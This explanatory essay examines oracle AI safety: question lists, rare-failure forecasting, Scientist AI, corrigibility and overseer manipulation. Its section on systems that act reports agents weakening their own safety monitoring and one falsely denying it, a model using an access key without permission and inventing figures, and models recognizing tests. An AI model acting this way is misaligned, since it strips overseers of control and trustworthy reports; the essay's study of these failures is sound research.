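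Most questions people want to ask an oracle have no formal statement. Whether a treatment will work, whether there will be a run on a bank and whether someone was right to stop speaking to a brother all depend on facts or values that no proof checker contains. Wentworth's fusion generator is a mixed case. An engineer could ask for a proof that a design yields more energy than it uses, within some mathematical model of the physics. The proof would not cover whether the design could help someone build a bomb, just as GPT-N did not mention that risk, because nobody had asked.

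Some formal questions are dangerous even when a machine can check the answer. The asker in Dai's HCH example wanted to know which action maximizes a given approximation of the user's utility function. If the approximation is written out in full, this is a mathematical question, and a machine could in principle check the answer. The check would confirm that the action maximizes the approximation, and therefore that it sacrifices whatever the approximation left out. A mistake in stating a theorem about primes leaves the asker with a useless proof, but a mistake in stating a goal can do much more harm, because somebody intends to carry out the answer.

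Researchers would most like to ask whether a particular AI is trying to do what its operator wants, but nobody has stated that question formally. To do so, someone would have to define "trying" and "wants" for a real system, precisely enough for a proof checker, and get the statement right without the oracle's help.

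## The view that no adequate list can be drawn up

People can screen questions with a permitted list, which bars every question not on it, or a forbidden list, which names the dangerous questions and allows the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs amount to permitted lists, as would a rule that allowed only formal theorems. Sceptics doubt that either kind of list would be adequate. The writers of a forbidden list have to foresee every danger, and sceptics think a permitted list would have to leave out so much that the remaining questions would hardly justify building the oracle.

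### Predicting what the oracle will do with a question

By early 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where Armstrong and Bostrom worked, had asked LessWrong readers for suggestions in a post called *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*. One reader objected to the request itself, arguing that a question could be safe in one context and unsafe in another. Its safety would also depend on the oracle's design, goals and starting knowledge, how people contain it, and what they do with its answers. Even if each of these five factors could take only three forms, every question would have 3⁵ = 243 contexts.

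Other readers' examples support this view. One asked whether even "What is 1 + 1?" might be dangerous, because an oracle might take all the resources it could get to check arithmetic for hidden contradictions. Another disagreed only about the oracle's design, replying that nobody would build one like that, since customers don't want near-infinite certainty and a company could not sell answers if it spent everything on one of them.

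Someone else suggested limiting the oracle to 100 kilowatt-hours of energy per question, roughly what an American home uses in three or four days. But that could be enough to set up a second system that does the rest of the work. Energy also spreads into its surroundings, so the limit needs a rule about which energy counts. One reader suspected that writing this rule might be as hard as making an AI safe in general.

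Whether a question is worth asking also depends on who reads the answer. In a simple game that Mattsson and colleagues describe, a treasure lies in one of two places and two rivals each search one. If only one of them searches the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise they share it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an AI tells one of them where the treasure is, that player's average rises to three quarters. If it tells both, each gets half, the same as without advice.

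Screening questions leads to a regress. The asker needs to know what the oracle will do with a question, but the oracle can think of things the asker can't. The asker could ask a second powerful AI, or the oracle itself, whether the question is safe, but would then need to know whether it is safe to ask that.

The best reply is that a short permitted list needs no general test of safety. In a close parallel from computer science, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers still often prove that particular programs stop, such as one that counts from 1 to 10. Some programming languages allow only loops whose length is fixed before they begin, so every program in those languages stops. Their users cannot write some programs they would like to write, but they never need the test that Turing proved impossible. A permitted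 list could work in the same way.

This reply defeats the claim that nobody can know any question to be safe, but it is weaker for a trained oracle. Programmers know what each instruction in a loop does, whereas nobody knows in such detail what a neural network does with a question, even if the question is a theorem whose proof a machine can check. Each question on the list therefore needs its own argument that the oracle will do no harm with it. Operators can limit the work by fixing one oracle, one kind of confinement and one use for the answers. A list of 50 questions then needs 50 arguments instead of 12,150, but the operators have to start again whenever they replace the oracle.

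### Whether the safe questions are worth asking

Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that even if the operators managed to write such a list, it would leave out the questions most worth asking. *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) considers an oracle that could answer the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" To answer correctly, the oracle would need a complete account of what the right thing is. Its builders would therefore already have had to solve the problem they hoped the oracle would solve, which was how to build a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that reliably pursues what is good for people.

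The argument is strongest if builders have to write the account of right and wrong themselves. An oracle that learns from human writing might acquire a good one without anyone specifying it. But its builders would still need a way to tell whether the code it gives them reflects that account, and they couldn't find out by reading the code unless they already knew what to look for.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more modest machine, a "tool" like Google Maps, which displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. He sketched it as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts each one's outcome, scores it by what the user asked for and reports the action with the best score.

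Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the sketch left four parts unexplained: how the program knows what the user wants, how it models the world, how it searches and how it explains the result. A program can't check every possible action, so it needs clever shortcuts. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. A planner that did better would have to do original research in computer science. So a tool that gives valuable plans would have many of the abilities that make an autonomous AI worrying.

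Explaining the plan is hard as well. If a chess computer tells a player to move a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle says a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold into the right shape. Builders might respond by having the oracle choose plans whose consequences the user will understand correctly. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, to show what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that death is near and certain, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the patient's beliefs were accurate. An oracle scored on how good people find the outcome could instead tell the patient something false if that led to an outcome people rated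 highly.

The worry about plans is older than this exchange. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, quoted Michael Wilson's warning that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimize the world through them. But Wilson thought an oracle would be much easier to build than any of Yudkowsky's proposals.

Yudkowsky made the usefulness argument most forcefully in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. A sponge is safe, he wrote, but building one does not stop anybody else from building something dangerous. He expected that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others could too. A careful developer, he argued, would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" large enough to stop the others. He gave destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, as a rough measure of the power required, not as a recommendation.

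People cannot do anything of that size now, or they would not need the AI. The plan would have to use facts that they don't know, so they couldn't foresee its results by reading it. Yudkowsky compared this to showing a correct design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. On this argument, nobody can check the answer to any question powerful enough to matter.

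Mathematics is now an exception to this rule, since the AI proofs of 2026 and the attack on HAWK were beyond human experts but easy to check. A plan that works through factories, governments and other people has no such easy check. So Yudkowsky's claim still holds for the plans he had in mind, but not for everything useful.

Modest questions can also help safety research directly. For example, William_S's entry in Armstrong's contest was about which criticism of a safety plan to pursue. A thousand such answers could speed up a research field considerably, as long as the operators watch for answers that are harmless individually but harmful together.

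Whether this is enough depends on how much time there is. Yudkowsky assumed that one group must stop all the others with a single act. If companies and governments agreed to hold back while the research caught up, a modest oracle would be very useful. He thought such restraint would only postpone the danger, because computing power and knowledge keep spreading. But a delay helps if the permitted questions lead to safer methods that other developers then adopt. He also wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out the single act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A list with some gaps might meet that standard, so his objection was that no list of useful questions comes close to it.

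### How much a clean test proves

Operators who cannot predict the oracle could instead test it in a confined setting, using questions drawn at random from the kind that people will ask, and look for harm. If a share *p* of the questions is unsafe, the chance that *N* random tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*N*. After 10,000 clean tests, the operators can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the unsafe share is below about 0.03 percent. That still allows up to about 300 unsafe questions in every million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

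Small risks also add up with use. If each question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 questions is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63 percent.

With 5,000 questions it is more than 99 percent. An operator who initially treated every value of *p* as equally likely should conclude after 10,000 clean tests that the next 10,000 questions have only about an even chance of all passing. Those odds would be acceptable for a chatbot that occasionally gives a rude answer, but not for an oracle whose first failure could be irrecoverable.

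In that case, a failed test is itself the disaster. One of the main points of *AGI Ruin* is that developers have to test a system at a level of ability where failure is harmless, then rely on the results at a level where it isn't. Yudkowsky expects new problems to appear between those levels because a more capable system has more options. But many harms come from what people do with an answer, and testers can read a dangerous design in a locked room without building it. Confined tests are therefore much better evidence about harmful answers than about a harmful search.

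Operators with a permitted list of 50 questions can test every one, but a safe answer in testing does not guarantee a safe answer later, because the same question can get a different answer each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained language models. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the model's most likely next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

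These models were small and the requests were openly harmful, so the figures give little evidence of how often a well-meaning person would run into trouble. They do affect how far an operator can rely on a list of approved questions. Even a hundred trials of a question give only a rough estimate of how likely it is to go wrong, and approval of one wording might not hold for another.

### Forecasting the worst question

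A small test can reveal more if it measures more than whether each question passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates an elicitation probability *p*(*x*) for each question *x*, which is the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. Two questions that both passed may have very different elicitation probabilities, perhaps one in a billion and one in a thousand. Much of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest values.

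They then define *Q*(*n*) as the level that only one question in *n* reaches:

P(*p*(*x*) ≥ *Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*.

So *Q*(100) marks off the riskiest 1 percent of questions, and among a million questions the riskiest one should have a probability near *Q*(1,000,000). Nobody can measure that with 1,000 test questions, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. First they turn each probability into a score,

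*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should roughly follow a straight line,

log P(score > *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Setting the probability on the left to 1/*n* gives the score that one question in *n* reaches:

*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, use the fit to estimate *ψ*(*n*) for the larger number of questions, and convert it back into a probability with *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

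Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, *Q*(100) is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and *Q*(1,000) is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of questions goes up tenfold. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a third.

| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
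| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

The test would probably have turned up no harmful answers, yet its results predict that some of a million questions will produce them quite easily.

To test this method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each question. From 100, 500 or 1,000 of the questions, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time with 900 test questions and 90,000 later ones. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that missed must have missed by a lot.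 Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method made them 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also tried questions that didn't ask for anything harmful. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and had it choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as gaining power or keeping itself from being switched off. Their forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad action was off by 0.05 on average. They caution that a model's choice on a multiple-choice test may not match what it does in a freer setting.

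This answers the sceptics well for behaviours that people can name and recognize, because it shows that testers can learn about failures they have not yet seen. Three of its assumptions are hard to meet for a superhuman oracle. Future questions must resemble the test questions, and Jones and colleagues left changes in what people ask to later work. Testers must also be able to spot the behaviour in the answer, so the method misses harm done during the search for an answer and designs whose danger nobody notices. Finally, the risk must vary gradually from question to question. If one question in a million sets off a disaster and the others carry no risk, the ten highest scores in a small test give no hint of it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also covers only deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

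### Later estimates of rare failures

Researchers have since reduced the computing needed for such estimates. Sampling the model repeatedly takes too much computing when a failure has a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. Angell and colleagues instead make an unsafe version of the model on purpose, sample from that and correct for the difference. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The real model's rate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell's group could estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples.

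Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the unsafe version in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They have the real model write many answers at once and regularly shift effort to the unfinished ones that the model's internal activity suggests are most likely to end in the failure.

A more efficient estimate still applies only to the model and questions that the researchers sampled. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and kinds of prompt. This fits the LessWrong reader's point that the safety of any question depends on its context.

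OpenAI has tried to test its models in the context that matters most, actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, keep everything up to a user's message and let an unreleased model write the next reply. Automatic graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers compare these forecasts with the real rates. In an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

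The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to reduce.

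Their study also gives a reason to distrust ordinary tests. When they asked a model to distinguish tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of conventional test runs as tests, but mislabelled only 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. A system that behaves better when it recognizes a test would look safe on any list of specially written questions. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem.

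Williams and colleagues concede that simulation does not catch the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations may also never give a model the opportunity to misuse its new abilities. The four deployments fell between August 2025 and March 2026, so operators of a permitted list would have had to reapprove it three times in about seven months.

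### Systems that act before they answer

Many of today's question-answering systems search the web, run programs and save files before they reply, so a question can have effects even if nobody reads the answer.

According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), a user asked an unreleased OpenAI model for the names and ID numbers of lakes larger than five million square metres. The model found the correct answer by running a program. Its instructions also called for a web citation, so it put a file on the internet to cite, without asking the user. In another case, someone asked for earnings figures in a California county. The model used an access key without permission, failed to find the figures, and then made some up and attributed them to the source.

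Nobody would put either question on a forbidden list, and a permitted list of plain factual questions would probably include both. In the lake case, the trouble came from combining the instruction to cite a source with the model's ability to follow it.

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two further cases from that month. Agents working on internal coding tasks considered whether to keep certain safety monitoring in place, but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Nobody had intended to give that permission. One agent later falsely told its user that it had not weakened the monitoring. OpenAI did not rank the cases among its most severe. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company suggested the behavior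 may be "benign" over-persistence, a tendency to push on with a task too hard, but admitted that it has no satisfying explanation.

Mathematics is no exception. An internal OpenAI model, trained to keep working for very long periods without giving up, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company said that during limited internal use the same model showed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

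Defenders of lists can reply that an assistant with a web browser and a command line is not an oracle. If operators take away the tools, the question about lakes can do no such damage. Operators could also specify, for each approved question, which tools the system may use. But a system without tools can't look anything up. Many factual questions would then be useless to ask or get answers from memory that nobody can trace to a source, though requests for proofs would be affected much less.

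The incidents are also weak evidence about scale. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's caution that its September reports describe single instances and do not show how often its models misbehave. None of the cases above led to anything like the catastrophe in Dai's story, and OpenAI found and reported all of them. They do show that a harmless question from a person with harmless intentions can lead a system to do something the person did not ask for, and no one could have discovered this by studying the question's wording.

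### What would decide between the two kinds of list

The two kinds of list differ most in the effect of an omission. Leaving a safe question off a permitted list means somebody goes without an answer, but the oracle will answer any unsafe question left off a forbidden list.

The case for a forbidden list therefore depends on how many kinds of unsafe question people have yet to think of. A method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could help here. Suppose two teams independently look for kinds of unsafe question, and one finds 40 and the other 50, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's kinds, so its 50 are probably about half of all there are. That puts the total at about 100, of which the teams have found 70 and missed 30. If they had only two in common, the estimate would be 1,000, and a forbidden list would be hopeless. The estimate will usually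 be too low, since researchers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

Someone also has to recognize forbidden questions when they are reworded. Theoretical work suggests that a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot, in general, catch every harmful request. A list of permitted questions largely avoids this limit if it accepts only exact matches, because checking for an exact match takes no judgment.

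The dispute over permitted lists is mostly about whether they are useful, which researchers could study with present models. They could give one group of safety researchers free use of a model, a second group only the approved questions, and a third no model, then compare their work after a year. If the second group did nearly as well as the first, the claim that safe questions are useless would be much weaker for research, though not for Yudkowsky's pivotal act. If it did hardly better than the third, the list would be close to his sponge.

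A second trial would test whether approved questions stay safe as models become more capable. Operators could fix a list now and put the same questions, with the same tools, to each more capable model, recording their forecasts beforehand as Williams and colleagues did. If approved questions stayed harmless through several generations, that would be evidence that arguments about a question's form carry over to stronger systems. If a question that had been harmless for years became harmful with a new model, that would support Yudkowsky's view that some problems first appear at higher levels of ability. The trial would have to stop before reaching an oracle as capable as the one in Dai's story, because putting the list to that oracle would mean taking the risk the list is supposed to remove.

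## The view that the oracle must be safe for every question

A list of permitted or forbidden questions restricts an oracle's users but doesn't change the oracle. Some researchers think this leaves the underlying problem unsolved. If a careless question can start a search for outcomes the asker would hate, they blame the oracle's builders for not making a machine that won't turn against its user, whatever the question. Wentworth similarly concludes from the fusion generator example that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions.

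No oracle could be safe for every question if that meant no answer ever leads to harm. Christiano granted in a 2018 exchange with Dai that his own approach would not produce a perfectly safe AI, since perfect safety would require a perfect understanding of physics and of every relevant moral fact. A weaker requirement is that the oracle never works against the asker, even when it makes a mistake or the question is foolish. Such an oracle might still design the fusion generator, but it would not begin the search that ends the world in Dai's story.

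### An oracle with no goals of its own

One way to get such an oracle is to build one without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by a group led by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, proposes such a design, called Scientist AI. The paper divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and argues that people risk losing control only of a system that has all three. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

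A system has a goal, in this sense, if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities for "cat" and "dog" has no such preference, but it acquires one if its training gives cats twice as much weight as dogs.

Scientist AI has a world model, which proposes theories that would explain the data and gives each a weight:

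P(theory | data) ∝ 2<sup>−*L*</sup> · P(data | theory).

Here *L* is the theory's length in bits, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Short theories that fit the data get the most weight. An inference step then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose two theories explain a new drug's trials equally well, but one implies that the drug will damage the liver in 30 percent of patients and the other implies no damage. The inference step averages the two and reports 15 percent. An ordinary neural network can fit the same data with either theory alone, so it might confidently report zero. Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both calculations. When the design came out in 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on specialized problems with short theories.

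The training data also needs preparation. A language model learns to continue text, so asking it for a full solution to alignment might produce a hostile AI's imitation of one. Scientist AI would instead store most texts as records of who claimed what and when, and separately estimate whether each claim is true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society FAQ in which the society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The system can be sure that the society wrote this and still give the claim almost no chance of being true. People could then ask how likely a proposed solution to alignment is to work, which is safer than asking what a solution would say. Something still has to write the proposal. In an overview listed by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, a generator supplies the ideas and a neutral estimator judges them.

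Scientist AI's design is meant to remove the motive for malign optimization. An AI rewarded for its effects on people can earn more reward by changing those people. Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset, so it can do better only by changing its own internal settings. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-term plan hard to carry out.

One of the theories might still contain a goal, a worry that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* traces to Christiano. The paper replies that extra instructions make a theory longer, which lowers its starting weight. Ten extra bits cut that weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a serious plan would need many more. Plotting would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions. This reply is good when the goal is added to a theory that would be complete without it, but weaker if a short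 theory produces a scheming agent by itself, much as natural selection, which takes a few lines to state, produced scheming humans.

In their later safety case, Bengio and colleagues turned the lack of interest in outcomes into a formal condition, "consequence invariance". Roughly, if two futures are equally likely beforehand, training must not favour a system because it would bring about one of them. Their example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The system announces the probability that the number will go up, and any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual one because the world responds to the announcement. A system with the goal of getting the number to 10 could announce 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be accurate.

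An invariant system cannot push the number towards 10 from both 5 and −5, because its behaviour at −5 must mirror its behaviour at 5. If it pushes up from 5, it must push down from −5, away from 10. But it can still push the number towards zero from both sides, because mirroring leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap themselves. They require only the training process to be invariant, since a half-trained system will make lopsided errors, and they acknowledge that outsiders would find even this hard to check.

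Their bound on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor depends on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might take 100 wrong "safe" verdicts per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 percent of otherwise similar predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

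Bengio's group offers this only as an illustration. The tiny number depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem does not assume. If one mistaken belief about psychology caused all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous predictors could be as high as 1 percent.

### LawZero's progress by late 2026

LawZero has published arguments and raised money, but it has yet to demonstrate a working product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, reports that Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and that it plans to show its first products in 2027. These products would monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm.

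In July LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI. In September the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

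LawZero's main publication of 2026 is its safety case. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, but adds that the case rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. Important parts of the system are still missing. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe what the step that turns texts into records of claims must achieve, but give no finished method for it. They also want to train the predictor from scratch, because a model that begins by imitating people might keep human drives. LawZero would therefore lose the head start of building on existing language models, although it could adapt them in the short term as less reliable guardrails.

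LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers switched off part of a model's internal activity at one sentence of a text, or added noise to it, and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Developers have used the switching-off method in training, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training. A model that can tell may behave differently afterwards, which is a reason to be cautious about any safety case that relies on behaviour during training.

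### Honest answers to bad questions

A finished Scientist AI would still answer bad questions honestly. It could correctly say that Wentworth's fusion design would work, or name the action that maximizes a flawed approximation of the user's values. Bengio and colleagues' safety case doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that requests for plans can bring back some of the dangers of goals, even without a reward. Suppose an owner asks what a company like theirs most likely did, given that its profit rose a hundredfold in a year. Suppose also that 10,000 of a million such companies commit fraud, and one in 20 of those sees such a rise, which makes 500. The other 990,000 are honest, and one in 10,000 of them sees such a rise, which makes 99. The accurate answer is therefore fraud,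 with a probability of about 83 percent. The predictor isn't trying to increase the company's profit, but anyone who takes its answer as advice will do what a ruthless profit-seeker would have recommended.

People can also turn the predictor into an agent, deliberately or by accident. They only have to keep asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out each answer, and include the results in the next question. A short program could automate this. Removing the oracle's own goals deals with Dai's search but doesn't stop people from supplying goals through their questions.

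### An oracle that stays correctable

Christiano's approach is to give the oracle good motives instead of trying to remove all motives. For iterated amplification to produce a safe oracle, every round of training has to preserve whatever made the original human's help trustworthy.

Christiano did not think this required complete knowledge of human values. He wanted to preserve corrigibility, which for him included accepting correction, helping users clarify what they want, and keeping them in effective control of their resources. Dai thought this required nearly human skill at understanding the user and noticing ambiguity, which an AI would lack in the early rounds. Christiano answered that he meant the AI should help as well as it could. Its skills could improve from round to round, provided it was trying from the start.

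In his terms, an AI can be aligned without being corrigible. Suppose an AI has a correct but indirect definition of its user's long-term values and pursues them effectively. It might take power away from the user for a while, because that would let it expand faster and keep the user safer. A corrigible AI would leave the user in control. If the user asks it to maximize an approximation of their values, it should ask what the approximation leaves out, at least if it is capable enough to notice that something may be missing.

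Small losses of corrigibility could add up over many rounds. Shah was hopeful because of the idea, associated with Christiano's work, that a nearly corrigible AI will help people correct its remaining faults. If each round adds one unit of fault and nobody removes any, there are 30 units after 30 rounds. But if people and the AI remove half the existing faults in every round, the total never exceeds two. This works only if the AI recognizes its faults as faults and people can keep removing them as it becomes more capable.

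Christiano hoped to learn this before anyone had very powerful AI, partly from experiments on how breaking a task into pieces can introduce optimization that resists correction. He also saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the pure version of his scheme.

A corrigible AI needs to know when to stop and ask. Shah expected a well-meaning AI to realize easily that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understood their values better. Dai objected that people's values determine which actions count as irreversible or high-impact. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering, and expects space settlement to multiply it, might regard a year not spent stopping that settlement as an irreversible loss.

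Another participant compared the problem to founders hiring a new chief executive. If the executive sees the business too differently from the founders, the result is often disastrous, however experienced the executive is. Christiano disagreed with several steps of this argument. He said that an AI that overlooks the moral importance of a decision might destroy a great deal of value, but it would not be behaving incorrigibly. This distinction means that a corrigible oracle can still cause a disaster through ignorance.

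### A careless copy inside the tree

In HCH, any of the human copies may ask a careless question, not only the person at the top as in Dai's example. At an error rate of one in a million, about 1,100 of the 1.1 billion copies in a ten-level tree would pass down a badly framed goal.

The copies above can reject answers that look wrong, and this may catch many mistakes. But the copies are all the same person, so they tend to overlook the same things. The copies below may not notice a problem either, since each receives only a small question, such as which of two schedules scores higher on a formula. The copy answering that question cannot see what the formula leaves out. So the tree could produce a plan that the user would hate even if every copy were honest and well-meaning.

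To prevent this, the human could learn in advance which subquestions are safe to pass down. Screening questions inside the oracle is more practical than having the public do it, because developers can spend months training one person and testing that person's habits. Every copy then inherits the result, including any rule the person got wrong.

### When the AI has to question the human

Dai pointed out that the original problem also arises in reverse, when a powerful AI consults a human. The AI must work out which questions it can safely ask, because human judgment, like a machine's, can fail on unfamiliar or persuasive material. A corrigible AI will often face this problem because it consults its user frequently.

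Suppose an AI asks its user whether they approve of a bad plan, and it can explain the plan in 1,000 ways, all truthful. Suppose also that one explanation in 200, or about five in total, would persuade the user. An AI that has learned to choose explanations people respond well to may choose one of those five without intending to deceive. The user would then honestly approve the plan, and the AI would proceed.

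A superhuman AI may predict quite accurately how its user will react, whereas the person in Dai's original story has little idea what the oracle will do. But accurate predictions aren't enough for the AI to know which reactions to trust. If a conversation leads someone to decide that they were wrong to stop speaking to a brother, they may have learned something or been manipulated. An AI that could always tell the difference would already know much of what it needs to ask the user about.

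Christiano proposed protecting the human overseers in amplification by showing them only small, restricted queries. A short enough message leaves no room for a manipulative argument, and people can check the possible messages beforehand. With a vocabulary of 1,024 words, there are about a million two-word messages, and a person who spent ten seconds on each could check them all in roughly a year and a half of full-time work. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible 100-word messages, which is too many for anyone to check.

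An overseer can still work on a long document by asking about its parts. The two-word message might point to a paragraph that the overseer never reads. Other copies would answer small questions about the paragraph, such as whether it contains a request. In principle, enough of these answers could add up to an understanding of the whole paragraph.

The drawback is that overseers can no longer use most of what they know. Someone who reads "Could you get rid of the old files?" uses years of experience with language and colleagues to guess which files the writer means and whether there are backups. Nobody can do that two words at a time, so the overseers would have to rebuild this understanding from explicit rules. Dai asked how much such an "impoverished overseer" could safely teach an AI about understanding language, modelling users and noticing ambiguity. The AI would have to learn enough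 to attract users and to protect their interests against competing AIs with bad intentions.

Dai expected that an AI much worse than a typical person at modelling its user would have to either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano found this objection reasonable but not decisive. He replied that skill at modelling the user is only one of the things that make an assistant safe, and he doubted that an AI of human-level ability would be especially bad at it. He expected that skill to depend mainly on the model's capacity and how training used it, and less on the early rounds of amplification.

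His reply concerns general ability, but the loss may be worse for the skill that matters here. To respond well to a careless question, an oracle has to notice ambiguity and guess what the asker left unsaid, and restricted overseers find these abilities hardest to teach. The restriction also amounts to a list of permitted questions, although here the list protects the human. As with a list of short answers from an oracle, messages that are harmless one at a time can add up to a harmful argument.

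### Asking the oracle which questions are safe

If the oracle is more capable than any human, people could ask it which questions are dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a similar approach, in which one copy of Scientist AI checks the questions put to another copy and the answers it gives. The checker estimates the probability of harm under each plausible reading of the safety rules, and the system withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

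In Bengio and colleagues' later version, designers first name a harmful event, *H*. The system then compares the predicted chance of *H* if it releases an answer with the chance if it says nothing:

Δ = logit P(*H* | release) − logit P(*H* | withhold),

where logit *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. It withholds the answer if Δ reaches a fixed limit. Suppose *H* is that somebody builds a nuclear weapon at home within ten years. If the fusion design would raise the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, then Δ is about 6.9, a thousandfold increase in the odds, and the system withholds the design. The asker does not have to think of bombs, as long as the designers did.

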